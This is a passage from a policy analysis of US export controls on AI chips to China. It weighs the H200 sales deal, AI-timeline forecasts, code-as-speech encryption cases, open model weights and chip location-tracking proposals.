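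Deaths in a war are tangible harms, and so is the imprisonment of dissidents whom the police find using AI. A smaller American lead in AI matters only because of what China might do as a result, yet many supporters of export controls talk as if losing the lead were itself the harm.

Thierer also criticizes security officials for what he calls threat inflation, and his examples include a former director of national intelligence. In 2014, he objected to the phrases "digital Pearl Harbor" and "cyber 9/11" because they compared cyberattacks with events that had killed thousands of people. Supporters of chip controls can point to better evidence, such as the Israeli and Ukrainian strikes that Feith described to senators, but those strikes don't show how much a given number of Nvidia chips would add to China's strength.

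Export controls meet the immediacy criterion least well. Delivering 1,000 H200s to Shanghai causes no immediate harm. Somebody has to install them, train or run a model on them, adapt it to a weapon or a battle plan, and then go to war. Supporters answer that Washington has to decide before the sale because it loses control afterwards. They are right, but that is an argument about irreversibility rather than immediacy. Critics of open models make the same argument when they ask for checks before a developer publishes weights.

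Supporters' case is strongest on **irreversibility**. The United States could not get the chips back or undo what Chinese engineers had learned from them. The damage would fade somewhat, because chips become outdated within a few years and a buyer who relies on Nvidia for replacements could later be cut off. Permanent domination through superintelligence would be fully irreversible, but the evidence for it consists of forecasts about a system that nobody has built.

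A war between two nuclear powers would clearly be catastrophic. Chinese companies taking cloud business from American ones, which Feith fears, would not be, because it threatens nobody's physical well-being. Supporters often list both in the same speech, which makes the commercial worry sound more serious than it is.

The comparison of benefits and costs that Thierer demands would have to include the risk that a precaution itself leads to catastrophe. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre that applies economics to regulation, discusses one such risk in *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*. China has a reason to leave Taiwan alone as long as Chinese companies buy chips from TSMC, since a war would probably wreck TSMC's factories. The technology analyst Ben Thompson argues that cutting China off from TSMC weakens this reason. If he is right, the controls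 make the war that supporters fear more likely, though nobody can say by how much, and Chinese leaders have other motives for wanting or avoiding a war.

Thierer would also let every new technology rule expire after eighteen months to two years unless lawmakers renewed it. BIS's frequent revisions have a similar effect, but the sponsors of the SAFE Chips Act want to lock the export limits in.

Supporters of export controls can make a respectable case that the harm from Chinese access to chips would be irreversible and large enough to meet those two conditions for a catastrophic-risk exception. Their case that the harm is probable depends on a chain of guesses, and their case that it is immediate is weak. Anyone who accepts the exception anyway is using a lower standard of proof for China than light-touch advocates usually demand of American regulators.

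### Four explanations for the support

Opponents of AI rules may support chip controls because they make an unstated exception for catastrophic risks, but there are other possible explanations. They may see the controls as ordinary strategic trade policy, in which a government keeps militarily useful goods from a rival and bargains over access to them. They may want to protect the economic dominance of American companies and their technology. Or they may be following their party and its allies.

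The explanations overlap, and different people can have different motives for the same vote. They do make different predictions:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe exception | Officials refuse dangerous sales at any price, and relax only when the danger falls. Supporters accept some prior checks on American models that could do similar harm. |
| Strategic trade policy | Officials sell older products and hold back the newest. The terms change as the two governments bargain. |
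| Economic primacy | Officials allow sales that keep foreigners dependent on American products, and restrict whatever would help them build their own. |
| Party and coalition politics | People follow their leaders and allies, and change position after elections, scandals and lobbying. |

### What the H200 deal fits

The December 2025 decision to allow H200 sales to China in return for 25 percent of the price is the best test of these predictions. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, told The New York Times that the decision was "nuts" and that China's leaders could hardly believe their luck, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026).

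The Chinese government was cautious about buying the chips. Brookings reports that the government approved some imports but attached limits so that Chinese companies would keep working towards self-reliance. At the end of February no chips had shipped, because American security reviews were unfinished and Chinese import rules were pending. Chinese leaders may have wanted the chips but feared depending on them. Their caution suggests that they didn't see the offer as a chance to win the contest outright.

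A strict catastrophe exception fits this deal badly. If officials think a shipment might contribute to a catastrophe, giving the government 25 percent of the price doesn't make it safer. The government's share of a $30,000 chip would be $7,500. If all of the nearly 880,000 chips that the Commerce Department had approved by May had sold for $30,000 each, the government would have collected about $6.6 billion.

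Charging for harm makes sense when the harm grows steadily with the amount, as with traffic or ordinary air pollution. When a little too much could cause a disaster, a fixed limit is safer than a price, a distinction the economist Martin Weitzman worked out in 1974. The administration also set a limit, but as a share of Nvidia's American sales. If American companies bought twice as many H200s, Chinese companies could too, so the limit protects a relative advantage but doesn't stop any danger from the chips from growing.

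Some officials may have thought the H200 was safe enough to sell and reserved the exception for better chips, which would be consistent with the catastrophe reading. BIS does still presume that it will refuse the B200. However, BIS seems to have drawn the line between the two chips to fit Trump's decision. The administration had also reversed itself on the weaker H20 within three months in 2025, though the military danger from that chip can't have changed much in that time.

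Strategic trade policy explains these decisions better. The United States offered China an older chip, the H200, and kept back the newest one, much as Western governments relaxed their Cold War limits on computers when better models came along. Washington also suspended the rule on companies owned by blacklisted firms after Beijing threatened to retaliate, as governments do when they bargain. Brookings defends the H200 decision by arguing that officials should weigh the advantage they want to preserve against the damage to other American interests.

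The 25 percent charge is harder to explain as strategic trade policy, because governments do not usually sell export licences. Brookings notes that some commentators consider the arrangement illegal. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids a fee for considering a licence application. Collecting the money as an import tariff avoids labelling it an export tax or a licensing fee.

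Economic primacy explains the payment more easily. If the aim is for America to profit from its position, it makes sense to sell the chips, take a share and make sure American buyers come first. That aim also explains why someone might want loose controls on chips and strict ones on chipmaking tools, as ICLE says Thompson proposes.

But economic primacy can justify opposite policies on chip sales. Sacks wanted more sales so that the world would run on American technology, while Feith wanted fewer so that Chinese cloud companies could not compete with American ones. Economic primacy also doesn't easily explain the ban on Blackwell chips, which Nvidia could sell for the most money.

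Party politics explains some of the timing. Republicans on the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to restrict future chip sales but refused to criticise the sale that Trump had just approved, and support for chip limits grew after the Megaspeed scandal. But nearly all of those Republicans backed Mast's bill after Sacks had attacked it, which loyalty to Trump can't explain. Brookings describes the people who objected to the H200 decision as China hawks from the Biden administration, which leaves out Mast, a Republican chairman, and Feith, who worked for Trump twice.

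Of the four, strategic trade policy best fits the government's behaviour, and economic primacy explains the payment. Neither requires officials to believe that a catastrophe is coming or to claim that AI is exceptionally dangerous, so they can more easily support the controls while opposing AI safety rules.

### The critics of the deal

People who opposed the H200 sale might have been making an unstated exception for catastrophic risk even if the government wasn't. Sullivan, the obvious candidate, isn't an advocate of light-touch regulation, and he had no need to hide a belief in precaution because he served in the administration that issued the 2023 order on AI.

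Sullivan's reasoning comes close to a catastrophe exception under one condition. In a January 2026 Foreign Affairs article, which Brookings summarises, he and Tal Feldman ask whether AI will accelerate towards superintelligence or level off for a long time. If superintelligence is achievable and hard to copy quickly, they want the United States to tighten controls on every part of the chip supply chain "to the limits of enforceability". That would leave little room for a 25 percent commission. Even then, their main concern is which country reaches superintelligence first.

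Mast and Feith are better test cases, because they belong to the party that wants deregulation. They fit half of the prediction, since Mast wanted Trump to refuse the sale and Feith's comparison with rockets suggests that a fee would not make it acceptable. But they gave military reasons for refusing. Mast talked about future wars, and his bill would have held back Blackwell chips for at least two years, according to Meeks. A temporary ban fits the goal of staying a generation ahead better than the goal of preventing a permanent catastrophe.

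The prediction also implies that anyone who supports restricting China's access to chips for fear of catastrophe should want at least some checks on an American system that could do comparable damage. Feith called Anthropic's Mythos a warning about future cyberattacks, but he told the Senate that export controls were consistent with light-touch regulation at home. Mast's views on domestic AI rules are unclear.

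Beall fits the catastrophic-risk reading best. The treaty with China that he raised as a possibility would also bind American developers. He stated his exception openly and applied it to both countries, so he is a poor example of someone using China to avoid the question of regulating AI at home.

### How soon the AI arrives

Strict controls look much wiser if AI will soon change the economy or the military balance on a very large scale. ICLE sets out the argument without taking a side. The controls deprive China of good chips now, but also give Chinese companies a strong reason to develop their own. The United States gains if AI becomes decisive before China can replace the missing chips, and may lose if it becomes decisive afterwards.

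Suppose that China would need twelve years to make its own first-rate AI chips if it could keep buying from Nvidia, and eight years if it could not, because its companies would try harder. These numbers are also invented:

| Transformative AI arrives | If the US keeps selling | If the US stops selling |
|---|---|---|
| In 3 years | China has plenty of Nvidia chips | China is short of good chips |
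| In 10 years | China still depends on Nvidia, and the US can cut it off | China makes its own, and the US has lost its leverage |

The United States does better by refusing to sell chips under a three-year forecast, but by selling for now under a ten-year one. This result assumes that controls speed up China's chip industry, which supporters of controls dispute. It also changes if the United States restricts chipmaking tools, because China would then need longer to become independent. This is one reason someone who expects slow AI progress can still want strict controls on ASML.

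ICLE contrasts several forecasts. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested that extremely powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he wants strong controls to protect America's lead in the meantime. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert notes that executives have been promising it within two years for some time and have their own incentives. He therefore adds a few years and estimates about 2030 or slightly later. Dylan Patel, a chip industry analyst, thinks the restrictions will help China win in the long run unless AI has a large effect soon.

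The controls began with a forecast of this kind. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War* and is quoted by Brookings, says the White House acted in 2022 because it concluded that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. Many experts then believed in scaling laws, the finding that language models improve predictably as developers add data, computing power and parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. ChatGPT came out a month after the controls, and people in Washington began to talk about superintelligence. If delaying China by a few years would let American companies reach superintelligence first and gain a permanent advantage, the controls could be worthwhile.

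Brookings concludes that this reasoning has weakened. If superintelligence is not close, looser controls would be sensible, because the existing ones mainly exclude American companies from the high end of the world's largest chip market and let Chinese suppliers take their place.

### Whether progress has stalled

Besides this logic, the Brookings article relies on the empirical claim that scaling "seems to have hit a wall", with modest gains on some tests and no dramatic breakthroughs. It predicts that future progress will come from useful applications, such as Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, and reports that some industry analysts now regard language models as commodities that differ mainly in price and ease of use. It also cites GLM-5, an open model that the Chinese company Zhipu built on domestic chips, and describes the model as similar to American ones at coding.

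The claim about a wall was doubtful when the article appeared in February 2026, and it looks wrong now. METR, a research organisation, tests how long a task AI models can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put GPT-5, released in August 2025, at about three and a half hours. By May its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, listed an early version of Claude Mythos at 16 hours or more, the limit of what METR's tasks can measure reliably. METR lowered some recent figures by up to a fifth in between, but that is far less than the increase.

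Other tests have moved in the same direction. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) introduced a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely, and the best model at the time scored about half a percent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the foundation's standard set-up. High scores on puzzles may not carry over to scientific research or military planning. The best score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, rose steadily by about 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026.

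So the evidence undermines Brookings' premise without proving Sullivan's alternative. AI can improve quickly for years without becoming superintelligent. The best American models could also keep improving while Chinese ones follow a few months behind, in which case the controls might gain the United States very little time. A person deciding about chip exports in late 2026 has good reason to plan for powerful AI within a few years, though its arrival by then is uncertain.

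Sullivan and Feldman ask whether AI will accelerate or level off, and Brookings answers that it has levelled off. The most important gap in the argument is that it leaves out steady progress, the possibility that recent measurements support best. Under steady progress, each year's chips are worth somewhat more to an army or a company than the previous year's, and the case for controls depends on how much China gains from each shipment.

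### Ordinary at home, dangerous abroad

Short timelines create a problem for anyone who supports strict controls and also calls AI ordinary technology. If AI will be powerful enough within three years to decide the balance of power between the United States and China, it is not what Andreessen called "a software application like any other". American companies would probably build it first, especially if the controls worked. The most powerful system in the world would then be in California, and Americans would live nearest to any accident.

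A supporter of export controls can reply that the danger depends on who has the technology. An American fighter jet is dangerous to America's enemies, for example, but Americans can be glad that their air force flies it. This reply addresses deliberate attacks by governments, but not accidents or criminals who misuse an American model.

The exception also fails to deal with theft. If Chinese spies copied the weights of the best American model, China would have a model that the controls had denied it the chips to train. Anyone who believes such a model would decide the contest should want American developers to guard it carefully, and hesitate to leave that to each company's judgment. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to protect them from theft. Light-touch advocates had other reasons to oppose the bill, but it's hard to dismiss that requirement while citing superintelligence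 as a reason to block chip sales.

The better reply is that AI can be useful to an army without being superintelligent. A model that sorts satellite images, steers a drone when its radio fails or finds flaws in an enemy's software gives an army an advantage. Governments already restrict exports of some ordinary equipment because it has military uses. American hunters can buy night-vision equipment in a shop, but exporters need a licence to send many types abroad, and this rule doesn't imply that the government sees night vision as a threat to civilisation. On this view, AI is also an ordinary technology with military uses, and an advocate of light-touch regulation can support restricting sales to China without accepting any forecast about superintelligence.

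This reply removes the contradiction. It also makes the catastrophe exception unnecessary, because the supporter is now defending strategic trade policy. But it weakens the case for very strict controls. A model that steers a drone runs on a small chip inside the drone, and an army could train many specialised models with a few thousand good processors. Feith's own figures put Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of at least 62,000 Nvidia B300s. The Chinese government could give the army priority for those chips and leave civilian companies to deal with the shortage.

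Supporters need an argument about scale to answer this, and Patel gives one in an interview that ICLE quotes. He says that training a model does almost nothing by itself, and that the large economic and military gains come from using it widely, which takes a great deal of computing power. An army that wants AI agents to search for software flaws around the clock, plan supplies for a million soldiers and run thousands of simulated battles may need far more than a few thousand chips. Lambert makes the related point that reasoning models use much more computing power for each question because they work through a problem at length before answering.

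There is little public evidence on how many chips a modern army could usefully employ. If it could use only a few thousand, export controls cannot keep AI out of China's armed forces and mainly affect Chinese companies. If it could use several hundred thousand, selling H200s in the numbers the Commerce Department approved could make a military difference, even if AI never becomes more than a very good tool.

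## Whether chip controls fit the claim that AI is software or speech

Light-touch advocates also argue that AI is software like any other, that code and model output are speech, and that technical knowledge should circulate freely. People often make all three claims in the same essay, but each is an argument against a different kind of government action.

### Three different claims

Andreessen called AI "a software application like any other". Ramaswamy and colleagues turned this claim into a policy proposal in a16z's March 2025 recommendations to the White House. They wrote that "there's no law dictating how to build a computer", although the law does punish someone who uses a computer to hurt people, and they wanted AI treated the same way. The claim doesn't directly address chips, but it raises the question of why a government would deny a rival the chips to run ordinary software.

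Andreessen is also the best-known source of the speech claim. *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen* (Gordon, 2023) takes its headline from the part of Andreessen's essay that compares limits on AI with limits on social media posts. The headline is a political slogan about what models may output. The legal version of the claim is that people who write and publish code are protected and should not have to ask for permission first. This version allows controls on a physical product such as a chip, unless restricting the chip amounts to restricting speech.

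*Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026) praises licences that let anyone "use, study, modify, and share" software. The notes to *Ben Horowitz* (2026), a podcast episode with a16z's co-founder, make the more practical argument that "keeping secrets was always a delusion" because Google and OpenAI employ so many Chinese nationals. Neither the case for sharing software nor the difficulty of keeping secrets applies to a finished chip such as Nvidia's H200. It can't be downloaded, so Nvidia can keep it out of Shanghai even if people there learn the ideas behind it.

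However, BIS restricts technology as well as finished chips. In export law, technology means the know-how for designing and making a product. Explaining an etching process to a colleague in Shanghai can count as an export, and so can explaining it to a foreign national in California. Someone who believes that knowledge should flow freely can accept a ban on shipping chips, but should object to this part of the controls.

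### The encryption cases

McCune said on a16z's podcast that requiring a licence to build advanced models would be "historic for software development". That may be true of building software, but the US government once required a licence to publish some software. Until the late 1990s, it treated strong encryption as a kind of weapon because foreign armies and terrorists are harder to spy on when they encrypt their messages.

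Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, noticed that the rules restricted encryption programs but not one-way hash functions, which scramble data so that it is very hard to recover. He wrote a program of less than four pages, called Snuffle, that could turn a hash function into an encryption program, partly to show that the distinction was absurd. When he asked the State Department whether he could publish it, officials told him he would need a licence, even for his academic paper. They stopped requiring one for the paper after he sued in 1995. President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department in 1996, but the licence requirement remained.

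Bernstein won by two votes to one in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). The majority reasoned in three steps:

1. Source code, the version of a program that people write and read, is expression. Cryptographers use it to state ideas precisely, much as economists use graphs, and it does not lose protection because a computer can also make use of it.
2. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. That gave them almost unlimited power to decide who could publish.
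3. The procedure lacked the safeguards that the Supreme Court requires when officials license speech. The Commerce Department had 90 days to decide or refer an application to the president, but the president had no deadline, and no court could review the result.

The judges concluded that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning that they stopped people from speaking instead of punishing unlawful speech afterwards.

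The second and third steps would apply almost as well to chips, because BIS has similar discretion and Congress has ruled out ordinary judicial review. If a chip were speech, the licensing system would probably be unconstitutional, so the argument depends almost entirely on the first step.

The government can sometimes justify a prior restraint on national security grounds. The Ninth Circuit quoted a test from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, which allows such a restraint only if publication will "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. The government did not claim that Snuffle met this test. The test resembles Thierer's conditions for precaution, and chip controls would again have trouble meeting the requirement that the damage be immediate.

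The majority stressed that its ruling was narrow. It did not hold that all software is expressive, and it took no position on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs directly. Judge T. G. Nelson, who dissented, thought even source code was mainly a tool for building an encryption machine, and that people who exported it were usually supplying that tool.

*Bernstein* has no force as precedent, although people still cite it as the case that established that code is speech. The government asked for a rehearing (Department of Justice, *United States Seeks Rehearing of Encryption Decision*, 1999). In September 1999, the judges of the full Ninth Circuit voted to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999).

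The rehearing never took place. In January 2000, the Commerce Department created an exemption for publicly available encryption code, according to the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, and the case went back to the trial court. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too strict, but a government lawyer told the judge in 2002 that officials would not enforce several of them, according to *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003), a press release on Bernstein's website, cr.yp.to. The judge ended the case in July 2003 without deciding whether the new rules were constitutional. Brausch's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2016) says she found that Bernstein lacked standing, while cr.yp.to says she found that the case was not ripe.

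The surviving ruling is the Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for his course on computers and the law. Officials told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence, but would need one for an electronic version containing the programs. The judges held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. They compared it to a musical score, which most people also cannot read.

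The judges also allowed the government to take account of what the code does. Officials would have to show that the harm they feared was real and that the rule would reduce it, but national security could outweigh the author's interest. The judges did not decide whether the government had met that standard, and they sent the case back for the trial court to consider the relaxed rules.

*Junger* binds federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, but not in California, where most of the leading AI developers are. Other courts have held that code is speech and still allowed restrictions on it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the federal appeals court in New York upheld an order that stopped a website from posting a program for unlocking DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

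Model weights are a harder case than source code. The training process sets their values instead of a programmer writing them, and nobody can read billions of numbers as an explanation of anything. This makes them more like the object code that the Ninth Circuit did not rule on. But researchers publish weights for others to study and build on, and a16z's notes describe the weights of Chinese models as "encoded values". A court could accept that publishing weights is a form of expression and still uphold a restriction if the government proved a serious danger.

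### Published information and open models

The developer of an open model does not usually need to rely on the First Amendment, because BIS's regulations generally exclude published information and software. Unclassified material counts as published if it is available to the public without restrictions on further distribution, and posting it on the internet is enough. A developer can therefore post a model's weights online for everyone, including people in Beijing, but the exclusion would not apply if the developer kept the weights private and sent them to one company there.

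This arrangement is close to what believers in free knowledge want, but BIS wrote the exclusion and can narrow it. The encryption rules that Bernstein challenged were an exception of this kind, since the government let people publish most other software freely. In 2020 BIS made another exception, for files posted online that a machine can use to make a gun. BIS could try the same with powerful open models. A developer who sued would then need the arguments from the encryption cases.

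The Biden administration stopped short of this in the diffusion rule of January 2025. It was the first general export control on model weights, and applied to closed models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, the same threshold as in SB 1047. BIS exempted open models on the grounds that their economic and social benefits "currently outweigh the risks", a passage that Ramaswamy and Perault quote. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, because restricting their export would have achieved little.

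Under this rule, a developer would have needed a licence to send a closed model's weights to an Indian company, but not to publish the same weights. Junger had faced the same inconsistency with his textbook. The control could work only if the owners of the best models kept them closed for commercial reasons, because then most important transfers would be private.

Most protests against the diffusion rule were about chips and the limits on individual countries. McCune was one of the few who singled out export controls on models. A reader of Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball's newsletter, objected that model weights, unlike chips, are "just information". The reader argued that preventing leaks of a model that really was essential to national security would take more protection than is reasonable for a mainly civilian product. The reader welcomed the exemption for open models but thought it confused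 the rule's logic.

The control on model weights never took practical effect, although BIS briefly restricted two of Anthropic's closed models by letter in June 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that many more American companies were discussing open models afterward.

### Andreessen Horowitz's defence of open models

Ramaswamy and Perault expect AI companies to compete increasingly over the platforms on which other people build models. They think developers will choose open tools because these are cheap and easy to modify, and that whoever supplies them will influence the values and habits of the whole industry. They say that 80 percent of developers who build with open tools use Chinese ones, and that open Chinese models accounted for as much as 30 percent of all AI use in some weeks of 2025. The second figure comes from a study by a16z and OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many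 models, so it may describe OpenRouter's customers better than AI users in general.

Part of their remedy is to promote American open models. They want the government to buy open tools, publish its own code and give start-ups cheap access to computing power. They also want to protect developers from rules that an open project cannot obey. For example, a law requiring developers to revoke a user's licence would in effect ban open models, because open-source licences are permanent.

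They make a similar complaint about SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care that a model's actions could be traced back to that model. They quote Ben Brooks, then head of public policy at the open-model developer Stability AI, who said this was like "asking a paper company to monitor what its customers choose to write or print".

BIS now expects something similar of Nvidia, which has to vouch for how a Chinese buyer of H200s screens its customers and handles the models trained on the chips. Someone who finds Brooks's comparison convincing should doubt that a chip supplier can know these things. A supporter of the controls can answer that Nvidia has a named customer and a contract, while a developer who releases a model openly doesn't know who downloaded it. That difference makes monitoring possible, though still not easy.

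Ramaswamy and Perault want export rules to keep exempting open-source software, since its developers cannot control who uses it abroad, but they do not discuss export controls on chips. They defend open models by treating AI like other software and by citing the benefits of sharing knowledge and competition with China. Their constitutional concern is that states may be regulating conduct outside their borders, and they do not rely on free speech.

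None of this rules out chip controls, and part of it could support them. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency in the Commerce Department, studied the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk they add beyond that of closed models. Ramaswamy and Perault approve of this approach. The same test can be applied to China. The Chinese army can already download Alibaba's Qwen models or DeepSeek's, so another open model of similar quality adds little risk. The army has far fewer substitutes for American chips, if Feith's figures for Huawei's output are right. An advocate could therefore use marginal risk to defend both free publication of models and strict limits on chips.

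The argument works only while Chinese models are nearly as good as American ones. If an American company published a model that was far better than any Chinese model at finding software flaws, the added risk would be large, and the same standard would count against publishing it.

Ramaswamy and Perault's hopes for American influence are harder to reconcile with strict chip controls. They want foreigners to build on American models because the supplier of a model gains influence over what people build on it. David Sacks argues much the same about chips. Dependence on American chips would give Washington more leverage than dependence on open models, since Nvidia can stop shipments but nobody can take back an open model. Supporters of the controls can best respond that Alibaba would use American chips to train the next Qwen, the kind of model a16z wants American developers to displace.

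### Whether a chip is like ink and paper

A supporter of chip controls who also believes that code is speech can argue that a chip is a good, because people don't read an H200 and shipping one doesn't publish anything. The judges in *Bernstein* did not suggest that hardware was speech. Their ruling extended to encryption hardware as well as source code only because they thought they could not separate the two without rewriting the regulations.

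This answer is incomplete, because a government can restrict speech by restricting what speakers need. Minnesota once taxed the paper and ink that publications used but exempted the first $100,000 worth each year, so only the largest newspapers paid. One company, the Minneapolis Star and Tribune, paid about two-thirds of the total. In *Minneapolis Star and Tribune Company v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down the tax because it singled out the press, and a few large papers within it.

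Computing power for AI could be compared to the ink in the Minnesota case. BIS chose its thresholds to cover the chips that train and run large models while leaving most other chips alone, so its rules are less general than an ordinary sales tax. If Congress required American companies to get a licence before buying more than 1,000 H100s to train a chatbot, a company could make a serious argument against the requirement from the Minnesota case, provided the courts treated the chatbot's answers, or the developer's decisions about how it should answer, as speech. Several states have considered or passed "right to compute" laws meant to prevent such restrictions.

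The China controls are easier to defend. Scientists use the same chips to forecast the weather and design drugs, and BIS does not ask what opinions a Chinese model will express. The *Bernstein* judges illustrated the difference with a building-permit law. A hostile city could use one to stop a newspaper from building a printing plant, but the law is not aimed at expression, so courts wait for evidence that officials have misused it. A chip licence resembles the building permit more than the Minnesota tax, although BIS openly wants to slow down Chinese AI.

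An American company could still have a First Amendment claim if the government misused chip controls. In *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, an article for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Noble and McSherry (2026) argue that the Pentagon violated the First Amendment by acting against Anthropic to punish it. An exporter that lost a licence because it had criticised the president could make a similar case without showing that a chip is speech.

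The Chinese buyer has no such claim, because foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020), which concerned a rule that groups receiving American money to fight HIV and AIDS must declare their opposition to prostitution. The Court had decided in 2013 that the government could not impose this rule on American groups, but in 2020 it allowed the government to impose it on their foreign affiliates. A cloud company in Shanghai therefore cannot complain in an American court that BIS has taken away its means of speaking.

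Americans could still have some objections after the 2020 decision. In *Bernstein*, the judges considered the author's right to speak, so it did not matter that his intended audience was abroad. Americans also have rights as an audience. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold communist propaganda from abroad until the recipient asked for it. If most American developers who use open tools rely on Chinese ones, chip controls could leave them with fewer or weaker models to download.

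A court would probably treat that loss as a side effect of a trade rule, since BIS is not stopping anyone from downloading Qwen. The Supreme Court accepted a much more direct burden in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), when it upheld a law that banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. About 170 million Americans used the app. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied, but found that the government's concern about Chinese access to users' data justified the law.

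The speech claim is therefore fairly easy to reconcile with chip controls. An advocate can believe that Americans may publish code and models without permission and that Nvidia has no right to ship H200 chips to Shanghai. This is partly because the speech claim covers so little. For example, a right to publish a model would not excuse a developer from protecting a closed model against theft, which SB 1047 would have required.

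### Why the software claim is harder to keep

Whether chip controls fit the claim that AI is ordinary software depends on what "ordinary" means. If Andreessen means that engineers build AI, that it has no will of its own, and that existing law can deal with most of the harm it does, he can support chip controls without contradiction. Fighter jets have no will of their own either, and the United States restricts their export. But if he means that AI matters no more than other software, it is hard to see why the United States should try to keep a rival from running it, since BIS does not restrict the chips that run payroll software.

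The government has tended to relax export controls on computing as the technology became ordinary. In 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4 desktop was fast enough to need a licence for export to dozens of countries, which Apple boasted about in an advertisement with tanks. The government raised the limit within months. It relaxed the encryption rules in January 2000, when people were already using encryption to shop online. Officials had several reasons, including pressure from American companies and the fact that they could no longer treat a product in everyday use as a weapon.

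The government has kept strict limits on exports of the best AI chips even though hundreds of millions of people now use AI. The H200 decision loosened the controls, but BIS still presumes it will deny export licenses for the B200. Those limits make sense only if AI has a strategic importance that most software lacks.

Some people who call AI ordinary also describe it as exceptional. Ramaswamy and colleagues compare AI to a computer in their March 2025 recommendations, but they also call AI models "crucial to America's national security" and give this as a reason for Congress, rather than the states, to regulate them. Andreessen predicted in a 2023 essay that AI will become the control layer for everything in the world.

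Comparisons with nuclear technology raise the same difficulty. *The State of American AI Policy* (Casado, Midha and Torenberg, 2025) discusses why people wrongly equated open-source AI with nuclear risk. Yet governments control nuclear equipment much as BIS controls advanced chips, by blocking sales to rivals and checking how other buyers use it. This doesn't make a16z inconsistent, because the firm has not taken a clear position on chip controls. But anyone who rejects the nuclear comparison at home and supports strict chip controls has to explain why AI needs similar treatment abroad.

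An advocate can instead argue that AI is an ordinary technology with military uses, like night-vision equipment, which fits limited chip controls. But that gives up the claim that AI is software like any other, because most software does not lead the government to restrict the hardware that runs it. Someone who takes this view can still oppose a rule such as SB 1047, but they have to show that the rule would do more harm than it prevents, or that existing law would deal better with the harm it targets, rather than simply point out that AI is software.

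## How controls aimed at China reach American firms and users

Export licence requirements keep Nvidia from shipping its best chips to Shanghai, but Chinese companies can still buy chips from a smuggler in Malaysia, rent time on a server in Singapore, or send an engineer to learn the technology in California. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has little power over the smuggler or the Chinese company, so officials and members of Congress usually try to close these gaps by placing new requirements on American companies.

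### Tracking chips after the sale

A chipmaker currently has to check a buyer before shipping, and the Chip Security Act would add tracking and reporting duties that continue after the sale. As introduced in May 2025, the bill applied the tracking duty to chips for export, so Nvidia would not have to track a chip it sold to a data centre in Ohio. The Commerce Department would also study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

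A company could comply by inspecting its customers' sites, by collecting sworn statements, or by having each chip report its position when it connects to a network. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) describes the last method as the hardest to evade. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains one version, in which a server at a known place sends the chip a signal and the chip replies with proof of its identity. The time this takes sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

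maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 400 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. The chip could be in Kuala Lumpur, but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a response from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow response is weaker evidence of location, because network congestion can also delay a signal from a nearby chip.

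In rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress says the location-verification method can locate a chip only to within tens or hundreds of miles and transmits no private data. A smuggler could unplug the chip, but the lack of a response would alert investigators. Faking a location for thousands of chips might require extracting a secret key from each one.

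The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, the bill's Democratic co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Infobae reports that Nvidia has not confirmed this and, according to Foster, never put it in writing. But on 30 November Nvidia said it would require some overseas AI cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying which chips they have and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 processors. The announcement makes it harder to argue that tracking is impractical, although the tool may fail against customers who want to deceive Nvidia.

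The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, and it is one of the three chip measures in the Senate's defence bill. John Moolenaar, of the House committee on China, defends it as consistent with the AI Action Plan, but the White House had not endorsed the bill itself by 11 November. Much of the resistance has come from chip companies, though Todd Tiahrt also objected to all three chip bills.

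### Checking who rents the chips

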